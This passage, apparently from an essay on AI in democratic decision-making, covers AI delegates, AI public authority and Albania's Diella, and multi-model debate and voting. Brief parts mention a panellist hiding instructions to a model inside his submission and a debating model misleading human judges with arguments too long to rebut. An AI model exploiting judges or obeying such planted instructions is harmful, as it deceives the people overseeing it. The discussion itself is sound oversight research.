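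Participants may have preferred taking part because they wanted to speak for themselves. One wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Inaccuracy does not seem to be the reason, since participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and their answers on this point explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction. But nobody in the study deliberated with other people, and participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare that with having an agent.

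Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and 13.9 points after an agent spoke for them. The small gap suggests that people can learn from a discussion that an agent conducts for them. Some of the change may be noise, since people seldom divide a budget exactly the same way twice. These participants also answered questions throughout the process, so they paid far more attention than users whose agents join discussions without their knowledge. *Habermolt* leaves open whether those users change their minds at all.

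### People who would otherwise be missing

Defenders of delegates can reply that delegates should be compared with the representation people would otherwise have. Most people will never sit on a citizens' assembly, and those who do can't attend everything. Anthis and colleagues point out that agents could represent people in many more discussions than those people could join themselves, including technical ones that would require training and ones that use information a company or government cannot share. For a care worker on night shifts, an imperfect delegate may be the only way to have a voice.

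This is a strong reply when the person can't come, but organisers have some control over who can. Camden could offer another date, a phone call or money for childcare, and a council that can fill empty seats with delegates has less reason to offer these. Without delegates, anyone can at least see that eleven people are missing. *Habermolt* warns that if delegates misrepresent people, they could distort a decision while making participation look broad.

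Organisers could report results with and without the delegates. Suppose 24 of Camden's 30 remaining panellists support a proposal, or 80 per cent, which is above the panel's threshold of 73 per cent. Of the eleven delegates, each using a recent interview on the subject, four support it and seven oppose it. Support then falls to 28 out of 41, or 68 per cent, and the proposal fails. The delegates shouldn't settle the matter, but the different result is a good reason for the organisers to phone the eleven absent panellists before the panel reports.

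## Can an AI system rightfully hold public authority?

Unlike an AI delegate, which speaks for one absent person, an AI decision-maker binds everybody. To do that rightfully, it needs public authority as well as good judgement. A retired judge may know the law better than the magistrate hearing a theft case, and may be sure the magistrate is wrong, but only the magistrate can convict. The question is whether an AI system could ever be so good at governing that it acquired the right to govern.

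### What refusing a better ruler would cost

Suppose that for five years Camden has a model plan its care budget, while councillors still make the decisions. Under the councillors' plans, 400 older residents a year go into hospital after falls that earlier help would have prevented. Auditors estimate that the model's plans would have cut the number to 250 for the same money. If they are right, 150 people a year go into hospital who would have avoided it under the model's plans. Anyone who defends the council's authority has to explain to those people what they gained from having councillors decide.

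Jason Brennan, an American philosopher, has made a similar argument on behalf of well-informed voters. If a jury ignored the evidence, the defendant would have a right to a new trial, because jurors hold power over him and therefore owe him a competent decision. Brennan thinks voters and governments owe the same to the people they rule, and his argument does not require a competent ruler to be human.

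The argument requires good evidence that the model is better, and that would be hard to get. Nobody in Camden has lived under the model's plans, so the figure of 250 is a forecast. People would also have to agree on what "better" means. The model might prevent the 150 falls by closing a day centre where lonely residents meet, and no auditor can calculate how many broken hips it would have to prevent to justify the closure. The case for AI rule is therefore strongest where people share a goal and disagree about how to reach it, and much weaker on a question such as whether people should have to sell their homes to pay for care.

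### "What makes you boss?"

The American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that this entitles them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right that her patient should stop smoking, but she has no right to lock him in a ward until he does.

A defender of AI rule can answer that the patient's lungs are his own, but a care budget is shared and somebody has to set it. If expertise doesn't give the model authority to do so, the majority's authority needs a justification too. Estlund replies that power over other people must be justified in terms acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so no group can justify ruling by claiming to be wiser than the rest. Majority rule doesn't require ranking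 citizens by wisdom. Estlund also cares about results. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally too, but he prefers voting after public discussion because he expects it to produce better decisions than chance.

He also warns that experts may have unidentified biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. A model could easily have such biases. If it was trained on records of people who asked the council for help, it might plan badly for people who never ask, and a test based on the same records would not reveal the problem.

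Estlund's own theory offers the other side some support. He imagines a flight attendant who gives orders to the survivors of a plane crash. They never agreed to obey her, but he thinks she has authority because it would be wrong of them to refuse. Perhaps it would be just as wrong to refuse the model and let 150 people fall. But every survivor can see the wreckage, and the attendant's authority ends when the rescuers arrive. The case for the model's superiority would depend on statistics that residents could reasonably dispute, and its rule would have no obvious end. If one day no reasonable resident disputed the statistics, residents could vote to put the model in charge, and vote again to remove it. Its power would then come from their vote rather than from being right.

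### Decisions that nobody can follow

The legal philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in decisions. He worries that officials will come to rely, one task at a time, on systems that neither they nor the public can follow. A sudden handover worries him less. He thinks a public decision is legitimate partly because people can take part in it and understand it. He also doubts that people will resist such systems, since the benefits may be large.

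Suppose a Camden resident's home care falls from 14 hours a week to 10. If a social worker cut the hours because she believed the resident's daughter visited every day, the resident can tell her the daughter has moved to Leeds. If a model reached the figure by combining 300 pieces of information, though, there may be no single mistake to correct. The resident could ask the model for an explanation, but its explanation might not describe how it reached 10.

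People don't always know why they decided something either. And the resident can contest a decision without fully understanding it, if somebody else can make it again. An appeal panel could visit her, look at what she needs and restore the 14 hours without finding out what the model had done. Danaher's worry is more serious for decisions that no appeal panel can remake, such as how to divide the whole care budget between home visits and day centres.

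### Four uses and six values

Lazar and Manuali identify four uses for language models, from summarising to facilitating discussion, and judge each by how well it serves six democratic values.

Three of these values matter regardless of what a democracy decides. Equality means everyone has the same right to contribute to the procedure that ultimately controls political power. Authorisation means those who govern act with the public's permission and answer to the public. Political participation matters because it develops civic virtue, which some philosophers regard as part of a good life.

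The others matter for what they achieve. Conciliation lets people with opposed interests live together, because losers can see that they lost fairly and because the search for votes produces compromises. Transformation happens when people change their aims through contact with their opponents. Collective intelligence improves decisions by pooling what many people know.

| Use | What it could add | Main objection |
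|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Makes it easier to take part, and for officials to absorb what people say | The summary may be slanted, invent things or miss rare but important points |
| Aggregating | May find a compromise that nobody had proposed | Losers can't inspect how the model reached the result |
| Representing | May follow a voter's wishes more closely than a politician does | The voter neither takes part nor meets her opponents |
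| Facilitating | Keeps an online discussion going | Democracies are short of willing citizens more than of facilitators |

Lazar and Manuali are most favourable to summaries, which could serve all six values if they were accurate. They want a stricter standard for a model than for a civil servant, because a civil servant can answer for her mistakes and can read only a limited number of submissions. Different civil servants' biases may also cancel out, while one model's bias would affect every consultation that used it.

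They are more sceptical about aggregation. They doubt that politics suffers from a shortage of proposals, and suspect that a new statement may win support because it is too vague to reveal a disagreement. They raise the familiar problem of accuracy with AI representatives, and add that political opponents expose facts that would otherwise stay hidden and that leaders sometimes propose things nobody yet wants. Agents that worked only from people's existing preferences would do neither.

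### Why a loser should accept the result

The need for conciliation, or settling conflicts of interest, best explains why Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions. They argue that a procedure for settling such conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. A majority vote meets these conditions if a constitution protects basic rights and permanent minorities. A resident who loses a panel vote by 16 to 14 can recount the hands, but she has no votes to recount if a model reads a paragraph from each of the thirty members and reports that the panel favours a cap on care costs. Running the model again might give a different answer, and a member with money at stake would have a reason to hide instructions to the model in his paragraph.

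Asking people to check the model's work helps only partly. In an experiment on generative social choice by Fish and others, 84 per cent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view of abortion policy excellently or exceptionally, but Lazar and Manuali expect people to be harder to satisfy when the result will bind them. They also point out that participants in such experiments resemble jurors, who have little at stake and no party telling them what to think. Ordinary representative government would work well under those conditions too.

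Part of their case is probably out of date, since it relies on mistakes that models made in 2023 and 2024, for instance when summarising long documents. The argument about losers doesn't depend on those mistakes, because even a perfectly accurate model would give a sceptical loser no way to confirm its accuracy. But that argument applies only where the model's output decides something. In the Habermas Machine, a loser can check the count of the participants' own rankings, but not the hidden election that comes before it.

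Lazar and Manuali welcome models in the informal public sphere, where people talk about politics without making official decisions. A model could moderate discussions there, rank posts by a better measure than how much they provoke people, simplify or translate official information, and answer conspiracy theories with evidence. It could even run a citizens' forum, as long as the forum wasn't presented as settling disagreements. They don't think models were ready for this work when they wrote, but they expect that developers can train and test them for it. They concede that no sharp line separates the informal sphere from the formal one.

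The division makes sense because people have to obey a bad ruling but can look elsewhere if a chatbot gives them a bad answer. But it may understate the risks in the informal sphere. Someone who misses an election because a chatbot gave her the wrong registration deadline loses her vote, just as she would if an official had thrown it away. A persuasive model that millions of people consult could also change the result of an election even if officials counted every vote correctly. These risks give governments a reason to have the models tested, but not to let the models make the decisions.

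### Central banks and agencies

Democracies already give considerable power to unelected experts. A committee of nine sets the Bank of England's interest rate. A rise of a quarter of a point adds £500 a year to the interest on a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage, while savers gain. Very few borrowers could follow the Bank's forecasts, let alone reproduce them. If every public decision had to be simple enough for the people who lose from it to check, the UK would have to abolish the committee.

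The usual defence of the Bank of England is that Parliament can take its power back, and that people answer for its use in the meantime. The government sets the inflation target at 2 per cent. When inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why. The committee publishes how each member voted, and MPs can question the members about their votes.

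Parliament could pass an act giving rate-setting to a model and later repeal it, so revocability alone doesn't distinguish the Bank from a model. The practical difference is that a government can replace one group of economists with another. If Camden let a model assess everyone's care needs for ten years and hired no new assessors, it would keep the right to switch the model off but might have nobody left to do the work. Delegation to a model is revocable in practice only if the public body keeps people who can take over and can get its records back from the supplier.

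A person could also answer for a model's decisions, as ministers answer for departments whose work they can't inspect in detail. But that person would need enough time and knowledge to decide differently. An official who approves 300 of a model's decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. She would take the blame for a mistake without having made a decision, which does little for the person it harms. Members of the Bank's committee, by contrast, can explain the reasons they acted on and vote the other way if they disagree.

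Whether an AI system can rightfully hold public authority also depends on the kind of decision. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should delegate to independent agencies only when they can state a clear goal and monitor progress towards it. Legislators should make the big choices about values and about who gets what themselves. By this standard, a council might let a model schedule care visits under rules that councillors had set, with a quick appeal to a person. It could not let a model or a panel of human experts decide whether people must sell their homes.

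The comparison with the Bank therefore weakens one argument against AI, since complexity alone can't disqualify a model if it doesn't disqualify the Bank. Some democrats would reply that central banks already have too much power, in which case the comparison doesn't support giving power to a model. Even a successful delegation would not amount to AI rule, because Parliament would give the power to an office, and whoever held the office would use the model. An AI sovereign would hold final authority, with no Parliament above it to change the terms, so the defence of the Bank could not apply to it.

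### What governments have handed over

Governments have so far given AI much humbler work, at least in public participation. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, produced in 2026 with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, examines 50 cases from 22 countries. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The study sorts the tools into nine types:

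| Type | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| Information development | Draft and adapt texts, images and videos |
| Sense-making | Group and analyse large numbers of submissions |
| Translation | Let people take part in their own language |
| Transcription | Turn speech into text and text into speech |
| Virtual assistance | Answer questions about how to take part |
| Moderation | Filter out spam, fake campaigns and hate speech |
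| Facilitation | Guide live discussions and look for common ground |
| Simulation | Show what different policies might lead to |
| Participation architecture | Provide online platforms designed for constructive discussion |

None of the nine uses of AI involves making the final decision. Moderation perhaps comes closest to exercising power, because software that filters comments affects who gets heard. Sense-making, virtual assistance and translation are the most common uses. Most of the projects are pilots or one-off efforts, and local governments have been the leading adopters.

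Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) gives two examples from 2024. In Cambridge, England, a tool that helped analyse consultation responses cut the time needed by about half. In Finland, the innovation agency Sitra used Polis to consult more than 18,000 people. Both were consultations, so public bodies kept the power to act on the results.

The study can't show how much power governments have handed to software in general. Its cases were found through desk research, and its chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, published by the OECD, cautions against generalising from them. The study also leaves out the ordinary administration of benefits, taxes and policing, where automated decisions are older and more consequential. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the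 government used a crude automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, though no minister had announced that software would have authority over them. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for many of the debts.

The OECD treats AI as a support for officials and participants, and does not expect it to strengthen the weak link between consultation and policy. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Using AI to summarise those opinions faster would not give an unwilling government a reason to act on them.

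### Albania's AI minister

Albania claimed to have gone much further. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a digital avatar called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, to oversee public procurement, according to the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025). Diella began as an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama promised that public tenders would be free of corruption, which is a serious obstacle to Albania's entry into the EU. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025) quotes him explaining that Diella "has no personal interests, she has no cousins", and that cousins are "a big issue in Albania".

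This is a small-scale version of the case for AI rule, and it has some force in a small country where officials often know the bidders. But the people who build such a system, choose its data and write the tender rules may also have relatives they could favour. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that within a year of Diella's introduction, investigators were looking into suspected bid-rigging at the agency that had developed it.

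Diella was never legally a minister. Two presidential decrees of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry that the constitution does not allow. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) describes the judgment, which the court reached in October 2026 and published in November. The court found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet. It described Diella as a platform that officials can use to process procurement data faster, and said that it has no legal personality and cannot act independently.

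The judges also said that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the constitution and the law give to public bodies. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), whoever holds the legal power remains responsible for anything an official does through an AI system. This clearly distinguishes using a model from being ruled by one. The court did not decide whether the decrees were constitutional, because the majority held that they were outside the kind of review the members had requested. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

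Diella has mostly served as a chatbot. According to a government video in Diella's voice, reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it had interacted with the public more than 3 million times since January 2025 and helped issue over 160,000 documents. The video presented procurement reform as still to come. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from Albania's Media and Information Agency.

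Rama has announced another system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. In *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promises that anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand. The promise is sensible, but it abandons much of the original idea. If losing bidders need to inspect every page, then having no relatives to favor was not enough to earn the AI their trust.

Even Diella's face has led to a dispute about consent. The actress Anila Bisha had agreed to let the state use her likeness for the website's assistant but, she says, not for a minister. She is suing for €1 million, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but allowed the case to proceed. Bisha could sue the government and Rama, but not Diella, which cannot be a defendant.

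### Candidates who promised to obey a machine

AI candidates for office have had even less legal substance. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* traces the idea to 2017, when the Russian YouTuber Evgeny Rodionov organised a petition to put Alisa, a virtual assistant made by the technology company Yandex, on the presidential ballot. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, found no sign that he ever tried to submit the candidacy.

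Later campaigns got further by running a human candidate. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve" and promised to let a chatbot collect voters' views and guide his votes in Parliament. He received 179 votes. In the same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said he would leave the decisions to a chatbot called VIC. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a chatbot cannot stand for office because it is not a qualified elector. Miller could run because he is a qualified elector, but he lost the election.

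If either man had won, he would have held the office himself and been free to ignore the chatbot. A voter who wanted the chatbot's decisions but got Endacott's own could have done little about it before the next election. If Endacott had kept his promise and the chatbot had chosen badly, he would still have cast the vote in Parliament and had a duty to explain it to the people of Brighton.

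## Does debate among several models secure democratic control?

In multi-model debate, several language models, or several copies of one, argue with each other before a judge or a vote settles the result. A council might use it if it does not trust one model alone. Camden, for example, might put a question about its care budget to five models from different companies, have them criticise one another's answers, and keep only what withstands the criticism. Supporters hope that debate will expose mistakes and bias, and make public bodies less dependent on any one supplier. Some democrats may also hope that rival models are easier to control than a single powerful one, much as a constitution protects citizens by dividing power between branches of government.

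### Three ways to set models against each other

Debate between models was first proposed as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people using them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that two models argue in short turns and that a person then judge which gave the most true and useful information. A judge who could not find an error alone may recognise it once an opponent has pointed it out. They drew an analogy with the theory of computation, in which a judge who can only check short proofs could settle what is thought to be a much larger class of problems by hearing a debate, if both debaters played perfectly. In their first test, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59 to 89 per cent when two opposing programs chose which pixels to show it.

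Engineers often run these debates without a human judge. Several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. If they still disagree after a few rounds, a majority vote decides the answer.

Models can also stand for different groups of people. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for policymakers. Unless the user supplies the stakeholders, a language model reads a policy scenario and proposes them, each with a demographic profile and a set of values. The stakeholder agents then make proposals and object to each other's. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that doesn't answer an objection concedes the point. The system then assesses each position by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the agents don't converge, it reports their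 disagreement as a result, which avoids a fault critics found in the Habermas Machine, which always produces a winning statement. *KITA AI* calls the system an aid to deliberation, "not a decision procedure", and warns against treating its output as a consultation with the public. It gives no evidence on how closely the simulated stakeholders resemble real ones.

These designs need different justifications. A verdict from a judge or a vote is more reliable only if the question has a right answer, while a map of disagreement is useful only if it shows views people actually hold.

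### Five models and one mistake

Suppose that five models have to decide whether a resident's savings are low enough for the council to pay for her care, and that each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chances of a correct majority are:

exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360

all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is about 84 per cent, well above what any one model achieves. (The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which models are right.) This is an instance of the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, when an odd number of independent and equally reliable voters choose between two options, the group's chance of being right rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

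If the five models always err on the same cases, though, they are like representatives who all follow one adviser, and the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Real models fall in between. Suppose that on half the questions all five give a common answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and that on the other half they judge independently. The majority is then right about 77 per cent of the time. Adding models would improve accuracy only on the independent half, so even a thousand could not raise the majority's overall accuracy above 85 per cent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on the votes of 28 language models in four tasks, similarly concludes that shared errors leave some error that enlarging a committee cannot remove.

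Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The nine models therefore had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, almost exactly the score of the best single model, whereas independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

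People also share errors, but apparently less. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models therefore can't be assumed to make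 better juries. Copies of one model are even less independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model, which would give five copies between 1.6 and 1.02 effective votes.

A vote can even be less accurate than the best model alone, because the other models can outvote it. In a test on Colombian law, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote can't identify which one.

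Some panels of models are more accurate than any of their members. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify which speakers at city council meetings are members of the public. Their majority vote was correct 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any one of them alone, even though all three used the same underlying model. They made different mistakes because they received different inputs. A council that wants independent checks might therefore benefit more from varying what each model reads than from using different brands of model.

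### What the arguing adds to the vote

Defenders of debate can reply that models which exchange reasons will correct errors that a simple vote would leave uncorrected. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this by separating the effect of debate from that of voting. They gave seven sets of questions to five copies of a small language model and compared the majority of the first answers with the results after two, three and five rounds of debate, in three formats. They repeated the test with another model.

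| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen model | Average accuracy, Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority of five copies, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate format, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Same format, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Debate usually beat a single copy but did not reliably beat the vote, and longer debates tended to do worse. On some question sets, such as professional medicine, debate helped the Qwen model slightly.

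Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Suppose a debater gives the right answer a weight of 7 and the wrong one a weight of 3, so it answers correctly 70 per cent of the time. It reads five answers from debaters like itself and adds one to the weight of an answer each time it appears. On average, 3.5 of the five are right, so the right answer now has 10.5 of the total weight of 15, which is again 70 per cent. A particular debate may push the figure up or down, but the average stays the same, and mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

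The explanation assumes that debaters count one another's answers without weighing the reasons, which a defender of debate would dispute. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a rival theory by Hu and others, who prove that debate can improve on the initial vote under certain conditions. The experimental results are also mixed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites a comparison in which debate did better at some budgets and repeated answers from one model did better at others. Choi and colleagues also relied mainly on small models, though they report a similar pattern for a larger one. A council could reasonably try debate, but it should compare the result with a plain vote among the models before paying for the extra rounds.

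Debate also makes a panel look more certain than it should. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave usable verdicts throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3 per cent moved towards the majority verdict the models had been shown.

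The reasons seem to have contributed little to the rise in unanimity. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdict, unanimity rose by about four-fifths as much. When he showed them random verdicts, the models tended to shift towards them.

Disagreement among the models is a useful warning. Before the debate, the panel was right in 65 per cent of the cases it decided by four votes to three and in 86 per cent of the others. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. An official who saw only the final 7–0 vote would have no reason to check it. The study has a large gap, since Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 pieces of code because of unusable answers, and contested pieces were dropped most often. Code is also very different from care policy. But recording how each model voted before it saw the others' votes takes almost no effort,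 and any public body that uses such a panel should publish those first votes.

### When a person is the judge

The evidence is more encouraging for debates with a human judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether contested claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two models cited sources to argue for opposite answers, and the judge could question them. In others, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

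Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after they heard a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser. Sceptics gained about seven points from debate, as much as people with mainstream views, even though people hold strong opinions on the subject. A single adviser did the most damage when it argued against a judge's correct answer, because half the judges then gave up that answer. This fits the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which an AI system moved people's opinions a long way while nobody argued the other side.

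Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, obtained a similar result with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but a single adviser did not raise it. The judges were choosing between two statements, so their final accuracy was only a little above chance. A weighted vote among several human judges did best, at 65.3 per cent. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but this estimate was far too uncertain to support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carries over.

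The gain became unreliable when AI judges replaced the human ones. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. Automating the judge could save a council money, but it would remove the part of the design best supported by evidence.

A clever debater could exploit human judges' weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem researchers identified in 2020: the side with the wrong answer can make an argument too long and complicated to rebut briefly. Camden's panellists, who had ten minutes for some discussions, would be easy to mislead this way. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words, and an assembly could set similar limits. Under such limits, a debate between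 two models would be a sensible way to help residents examine a disputed forecast of care costs, and better than giving them one adviser.

### Agreement about what is at stake

All these experiments assume there is a right answer, since otherwise nobody could score the judges. Events will show whether a forecast of care costs was right, but not whether people should have to sell their homes to pay for care. If five models agree that they should, the jury theorem gives no reason to believe them, because it is about the probability of being correct.

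Some political scientists therefore assess deliberation instead by whether a group has reached meta-consensus. This means that its members agree on which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, even if they still prefer different options. A homeowner and a tenant might both accept that the choice depends on how to weigh inheritance against fair taxation. They may still vote on opposite sides, but each can now see how the other's weighting leads to the other's vote.

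The Deliberative Reason Index is a way to measure this. Before and after a discussion, participants rate how far they agree with a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 of them, and rank a smaller number of policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. Both figures are correlations, which run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If two people share most of their considerations, they should also rank the policies in much the same way, and if they share few, their rankings should differ. The gap between the two correlations shows how far the pair departs from this pattern. Here is an invented example with three residents:

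| Pair | Similarity of considerations | Similarity of policy rankings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner and tenant | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Homeowner and care worker | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tenant and care worker | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The index is

DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × (sum of the gaps)

which gives 1 − (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.4. The tenant and the care worker disagree about nearly everything and still have a small gap, because they differ over the policies about as much as they differ over the reasons. The homeowner and the tenant lower the score most. If discussion brought their rankings closer, the score would rise. It would also rise if they found that they had less in common than they thought and kept their rankings. With a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the index would be 0.6.

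*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives the formula in this form and states that the index runs from −1 to 1. The upper limit is correct, but the index can fall below −1. If two people rate every consideration alike but rank the policies in opposite orders, their gap is 2, and a group of just those two would score 1 − 4, or −3. This does not affect comparisons of a group's scores before and after a discussion.

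### Models in a citizens' assembly

Flechtner used the index to test whether groups of language models can deliberate about values. He reports 1,980 runs, each with five agents, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had considered. The runs covered 11 configurations, two of which mixed models from different developers, and used models from five developers in all. In a third of the runs, the agents only answered the survey twice. In the rest, they also discussed the topic for two rounds, and were either simply asked to deliberate or explicitly told to give reasons, respect others and consider the common good.

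| Measure | Human participants | Groups of models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Spread of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Spread of views after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The first row covers both kinds of instruction and the others cover the explicit kind. The spread is the average distance between two members' survey answers.

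The models were about as courteous as people and justified their positions about as well. An organiser who read only the transcripts would probably conclude that they had deliberated. But their gain in shared reasoning was less than a third of the human gain, and its margin of error includes zero. The gain was largest, at about 0.24, on what to do about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. On Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, the score fell. Flechtner infers that models do better on practical questions than on contested ones, which is plausible, but twelve topics are too few to establish it.

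The lack of diversity is clearer. The agents began with about a third of the spread of views found in human assemblies. People's views moved closer together during discussion, while the agents' moved slightly further apart. Flechtner notes that the agents rarely defended incompatible positions, and mostly elaborated different parts of a view they already shared. (Agents on Habermolt, which wrote on behalf of real users, also produced strikingly similar opinions.)

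Part of the sameness comes from the set-up, because agents built on the same model had the same instructions and differed only in when they spoke. Using models from different developers raised the starting spread to about 9.5, still only half the human level. Flechtner also gave the agents personas. He sorted real assembly members into five groups by their survey answers, turned each group into a written description of a viewpoint, and assigned one description to each agent. In 60 runs on three topics, the starting spread rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve.

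In human assemblies on those topics, discussion brought people closer on both considerations and policies, and somewhat more on policies. The agents with personas moved closer only on considerations. Flechtner takes this as a sign that models adjust their reasons to fit their conclusions. The personas emphasised what set each group apart, so a simpler explanation may be that the agents started with exaggerated views on the considerations and then moderated them. Sixty runs can't separate the two explanations, but either way, varied personas did not make the agents reason together as people do.

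Flechtner tested ordinary models with ordinary instructions, and special training might improve them. The index also does not measure some things that matter in a real assembly, such as whether participants feel recognised by others. Still, a council has no basis for treating a system's conclusions as the result of deliberation if the system lacks even the outward pattern of shared reasoning. Flechtner suggests also using the index on human groups, to find out whether people who deliberate through the Habermas Machine come to understand one another's reasons or merely accept a convenient wording.

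### Simulation as rehearsal

Simulated deliberation is easier to defend when it complements human assemblies. A trainee facilitator could practise on simulated panellists, interrupting when the conversation becomes heated and seeing how it continues. Camden's organisers could have rehearsed their ranking exercise and perhaps discovered that 71 ideas were too many to rank. When a new disease appears, a health official has no time to recruit an assembly, but she could generate a debate about quarantine rules within minutes and ask community groups to correct a summary of it within days. In each case, people can react to the simulation and are free to reject all of it.

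Some supporters would also use simulations in place of assemblies that a council can't afford. Flechtner's results are stronger evidence against this use than against rehearsal, because a trainee can learn from an artificial argument, but a council that wants to know what residents would conclude needs something close to their real range of views. A discussion among five agents also doesn't teach residents about the care system, let them meet their opponents or make them more willing to accept a decision.

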